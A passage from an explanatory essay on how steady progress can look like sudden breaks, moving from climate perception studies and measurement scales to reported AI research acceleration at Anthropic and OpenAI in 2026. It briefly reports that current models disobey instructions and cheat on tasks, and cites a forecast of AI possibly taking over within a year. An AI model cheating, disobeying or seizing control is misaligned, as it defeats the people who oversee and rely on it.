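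In a separate experiment with about 390 people, Liu and colleagues asked whether the data departed markedly from its usual pattern at some point. There was no such point, because the researchers had made the town warm at a constant rate. But 73% of those who saw the lake's record said there was one, as did 56% of those who saw the temperatures. People who saw a break also gave higher ratings for the effect of climate change. Some of them may have meant a single odd winter, which would also fit the question's wording. But people who saw the lake's record agreed more closely on the year than those who saw the temperatures, which suggests that many were seeing the same boundary.

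This is probably because temperatures vary so much from year to year that a slow rise is hard to see. A lake that freezes in most early winters and few late ones seems to have two periods with a break between them. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model to detect such breaks, and it too produced sharper ones in the lake's record. By their description, though, the model assumes there is a break and estimates where it is, so it explains why people agree on the year better than why they see a break at all. Emotion may also play a part, since a lake that no longer freezes means no more skating. When the researchers replaced "froze" with a neutral temperature label, the change made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

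News about AI, like the lake's record, often reports only whether something happened, such as a system passing a professional exam or beating a champion. A run of such reports might make steady progress look abrupt. No published experiment seems to have tested this by showing people a record of AI's progress and asking whether they saw a break. The lake study is also an imperfect guide, because participants saw eighty years of data in a couple of minutes, whereas news about AI arrives a little at a time.

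### How the scale can make or hide a break

The choice of scale can change the shape of a progress curve, even when people read the curve correctly. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the roughly linear rise in chess programs' ratings means that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord finds it unclear, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, whether linear or exponential growth better describes their progress.

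A third measure is the share of games a program wins. The table follows an imaginary program that gains 50 Elo points a year and leaves out draws.

| Year | Rating compared with the champion's | Odds of beating the champion | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 below | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | 400 below | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | Equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 400 above | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | 800 above | 100 to 1 | 99% |

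The program improves at the same pace throughout. Someone who follows its rating sees a straight line, and someone who follows the odds sees ever larger gains. A chess fan who only counts wins against the champion sees almost no change for eight years, a dramatic change over the next sixteen, and then almost none again. None of them is mistaken. The win count is what the champion most wants to know, but it is a poor way to forecast when the program will catch him.

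Some scales can even turn steady progress into singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by two percentage points a year. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50, and in the fifth year it becomes infinite, which means only that the system now gets every task right. METR's measure, the length of task an AI can complete, is somewhat similar. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but a system that reached it might still be unable to learn new things as people do.

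However, switching from odds to ratings could not remove singular growth, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. Ord's example works because reliability cannot exceed 100%, while the time between mistakes has no upper limit.

Researchers argued at length about how to measure the improvement of language models as they grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which only the larger models had and which nobody could have predicted by extending the small models' results. For example, scores in some kinds of arithmetic stayed near zero as the models grew and then rose steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the steepness often came from the scoring, because many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer.

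Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily with size, from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The share of completely correct answers then rises from 0.03% to 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%. On a test with a hundred questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

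Scoring does not seem to explain every sudden improvement. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text, rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Developers who want a warning should use the most gradual measure they can find, since it may start to change years before the others. But the change is still sudden for someone who needs a fully correct answer, such as a bookkeeper who cannot use a total with one wrong digit.

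### Surprise and adaptation

The errors described so far mostly make change seem more abrupt than it is. Adaptation has the opposite effect, because people can get used to a gradual change so quickly that they hardly notice it. Liu and colleagues mention a survey in which many people in Florida could not tell that their area had warmed over five years. Their sense of the risk depended more on their politics and beliefs than on the temperature. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion social media posts from the United States. They found that people judged whether the weather was unusual by comparing it with the last few years, not with the more distant past. When unusual temperatures recurred, people soon stopped commenting on them, but the posts showed that people still disliked the temperatures.

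The last finding suggests that adaptation has limits. Altman is right that people soon stop remarking on abilities that would once have amazed them, but that does not show they are coping well. Someone who has lost work to AI may suffer just as much after the subject stops being news.

People who expect change to continue at its recent pace may be surprised by accelerating change or adapt to it, depending on how often they look. Suppose an AI's ability doubles every year, and people expect it to rise by as much before their next look as it did between their last two. The less often they look, the more they will underestimate its ability.

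| Time between looks | Actual ability compared with what they expected |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.3% higher |
| One year | 33% higher |
| Five years | 16 times as high |
| Ten years | 512 times as high |

An engineer and a politician might both extrapolate AI progress in a straight line while the AI's ability grows at a constant exponential rate. The engineer uses the AI all the time, so she corrects her forecast every month, while the error is still too small to notice. She could go ten years without being badly surprised, even as ability rose a thousandfold. The politician considers the subject every five years, and each time the AI's new abilities seem to have come from nowhere.

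Checking often keeps the engineer's forecasts accurate only while ability takes much longer to double than the time between her checks. If ability began to double every month, her monthly forecasts would be as far off as the forecasts of someone who checked once a year were before the change. She could start checking every few days, which better measurements would make easier, but legislatures and schools could not do the same because their terms are fixed.

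## What has been seen since AI began to speed up AI research

AI now does part of the research that produces better AI, so some of these predictions can be checked against events. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from public tests or from figures that AI companies publish about themselves. In November 2026, METR added the results of an outside investigation of one company, Anthropic.

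### A test that leapt and an index that didn't

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve but AI at first almost entirely failed. AI quickly improved, according to the foundation's scores for three leading systems run with the same standard software.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Score read as odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
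| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

If the score is treated as a chance of success, which is only roughly right, the odds improved about threefold a month both from March to July and from July to September. Three measurements can't establish a trend, but these show no sign of a jump. Someone who saw only the March and September scores might still reasonably conclude that AI had suddenly acquired a new ability.

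On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working memory. The model was the same in both cases, so comparing 99.9% with the 0.5% from March would mix progress in AI with a change in test conditions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose much more steadily. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The gain was 17 points, and Epoch's trend of 14 to 15 points a year would have produced 15 or 16 over that period, so Astra was at most a month or two ahead of the trend.

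Both results can be right, because people who design a new test usually choose tasks that current AI cannot do. Scores start near zero, and if AI keeps improving they have to climb steeply at some point. ARC-AGI-3 also had no trend before March, so AI Impacts' method could not count the rise as a jump. The index is the better guide to the general pace of progress, but a company that needed the skills ARC-AGI-3 tests would still have found AI nearly useless in the spring and fairly capable by the autumn.

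The index shows one clear change of pace. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, going from roughly 8 points a year to 15. This change came too early for AI research assistants to be the main cause. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI still gave engineers little or no measurable help in February 2025.

Growth in METR's time horizons has sped up too. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update of January 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises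 tasks and is rewarded for success, and couldn't keep this up once it made up a large part of their budgets.

The measure became unreliable as horizons grew longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as for older models. Someone who needed dependable work would have seen hardly any improvement. METR had so few long tasks that the upper end of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours. By May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it regards anything above that as unreliable with its present tasks. An acceleration after the spring of 2026 would therefore not have shown up clearly in this measure.

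### How much of the research AI does

By the companies' own figures, AI's share of the work has risen very quickly. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), an article on a September 2026 paper that cites Anthropic's data, reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

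Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, but the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

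OpenAI reports more modest figures in *Research acceleration*. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were therefore better at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had at least doubled in seven months. That is fast, but it would not look like a break to anyone who tracked it.

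The agents' success also depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says people are still central to its research, but its researchers clearly value the agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% in a month. Researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

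Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher than any estimate of overall progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

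Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one interpretation of that figure: Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

A twelvefold gain on some tasks can still mean a much smaller gain overall. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would go only 2.2 times as fast. On this simple picture, any large further speedup has to come from AI taking over work it cannot yet do. OpenAI's breakdown by type of task is therefore more informative than a poll about productivity.

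### Whether the pace has doubled

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

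METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other causes contributed substantially in late 2025. If so, AI supplied about 0.7 years of the extra 0.9 years of progress per year.

Other estimates vary a good deal, as do METR's own when it changes the method.

| Estimate for Anthropic | Pace compared with before |
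|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 |

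Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, draws attention to the last two rows. The fall to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors and that the industry as a whole has accelerated less. That would help reconcile METR's result with Epoch's steady index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR, including that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

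The public also cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

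Anthropic's official position until then had been that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same August report, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Reporting only whether a company has passed a threshold is like recording only whether a lake froze, because it puts 1.97 and 2.03 on opposite sides of a line although they describe almost the same situation.

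According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its progress to impress investors, at least in that document.

The finding also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) had written in September, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns were diminishing, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. The last claim was reasonable on the evidence of public models, but it is now doubtful for at least one company. His argument about diminishing returns still stands. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the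 last, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

Even if METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic's progress has sped up rather than jumped. After a year at the new rate, its models were less than a year ahead of the old trend. Whether the pace will keep rising depends on the strength of the feedback, which Cunningham and colleagues had judged too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it acknowledges its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

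### How steady progress reaches the public in steps

Outsiders mostly judge AI by the models they can use, and these are not always the best ones. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, without releasing them. Their results helped raise the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the acceleration is visible only when these internal models are included. He adds that the companies run their AIs with far more computing power than customers do, so they can get more out of the same model.

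Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point every month, and the company releases its latest version in months 0, 2 and 10. The company's engineers see ten equal improvements. The public sees a gain of two points, no change for eight months, and then a gain of eight points in a day.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, but the timing of releases was probably not the whole explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, named for its estimate of the gain, suggests that Mythos belonged to a new class of larger models. Training a much larger model is a single decision, so the step would have been partly real even for people inside Anthropic. The article says progress might slow again afterwards. It also warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own tests, which would make the gain look bigger than it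 was.

A fixed delay before release also matters more as progress speeds up. If the public always gets models six months late, a company that gains 15 points a year is 7.5 points ahead of what the public can see. If its pace doubles, its lead grows to 15 points even though it is no more secretive.

A safety problem can widen the gap further. In September 2026 Reuters reported that, after internal tests, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The next model the public received was GPT-6.2 Astra. Although a version had been skipped, Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found the new model more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and mostly kept using an older competing model.

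Warnings can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. At twice the old pace, progress that used to take more than seven months would fit into those 16 weeks.

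In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledges that outside observers and policymakers find it difficult to judge how fast progress is because most research happens inside the leading companies. One remedy is to publish measures that don't depend on releases. OpenAI has begun to share how its base models' ability to predict text changes over time, which tends to improve more gradually than scores on difficult tasks.

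### What different observers believe

The people who run the leading laboratories increasingly talk as if recursive self-improvement (RSI) has started. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was beginning across the industry and urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *2027*, on the blog therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors two weeks later that he expected AI to speed up its own development further over the next year.

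Some outsiders go further. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) describes six days in November in which an Anthropic mathematician released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and two laboratories posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture within five hours of each other. A claimed proof may turn out to be wrong, but the account shows how events look to someone who follows AI news closely when several results arrive together, each of which would have dominated the headlines a few years ago.

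Mathematicians have perhaps come closest to experiencing a break. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve school competition problems in 2024. It reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famously hard questions, in 88 hours. Anyone watching every stage could have seen AI solving harder and harder problems, but professional mathematicians had little practical reason to care until it reached research problems, many of which it then solved within months.

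Most businesses have noticed much less. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were using AI agents on a larger scale, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Programmers are an exception. Anthropic says people who use its coding agent now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

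AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than these surveys might suggest. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth can accelerate even when each firm keeps growing at the same rate. For example, if one firm earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

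Expert forecasts are spread over decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer, assuming it happens this century, was 2050. The institute thinks recent test results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Patel now expects AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

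Others besides Patel changed their minds. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Within days of METR's report, several well-known forecasters moved their predictions forward. For these people the break was in their expectations, which changed when they learned about progress that had been under way for a year, even though the report revealed no new ability and no jump in any index. Mowshowitz was less surprised because the laboratories had been saying much the same thing for months.

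One of those forecasters was Christiano, the leading gradualist. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has called for a pause and now thinks very rapid progress is likely very soon, with AI possibly taking over within six to twelve months. This is less of a reversal than it may sound, because Christiano had always expected the last stages to be extremely fast, after several years in which weaker AI visibly changed the world. The flat profit figures are a bigger problem for that view, because they suggest that the visible changes may be limited to a few industries when the fast stage begins.

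### Whether an explosion has begun

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues), which addresses the question directly. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. All 22 wrote in a personal capacity. They define an intelligence explosion as a period that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

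By that definition it has not started, and the paper reaches the same conclusion, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). Doubling the pace would fit a year's research into six months. But the paper also concludes that the newest systems are probably close to the turning point. It estimates that, if nothing slowed the process, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year's research would take about five weeks. The estimate is based partly on the ability to copy AI systems. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI today, but once AI matched expert researchers, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of them.

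Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. According to Stan, their paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 if the current trend in task length continues for well over a year beyond the range METR can measure reliably. The researchers also expect obstacles, because current models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, and data and computing power are limited.

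The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people are reading too much into the laboratories' charts. He points out that Anthropic still says none of its research has reached the highest level of automation. He sees a precedent in software firms, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but ship new features only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. On this view, even complete automation of the tasks would produce no discontinuity.

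METR's finding is some evidence against the precedent, because it concerns the models that the research produces and not just the amount of code that goes into it. But it doesn't refute his prediction about the work in between. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was speeding them up mainly as an assistant, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Patel expects this to matter less in AI research than in mathematics, since a laboratory can benefit from a training method that works even if nobody understands why. His argument is reasonable for ideas that take little compute to test, but weaker for ideas that need a full-sized model.

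Training a large model takes three months or more, which Exame lists among the paper's obstacles. If progress became ten times as fast and training runs still took three months, each run would span about two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Laboratories could make smaller updates to models in the meantime, or find a way to shorten the runs. Otherwise, even their own engineers would start to see progress arrive in large steps.
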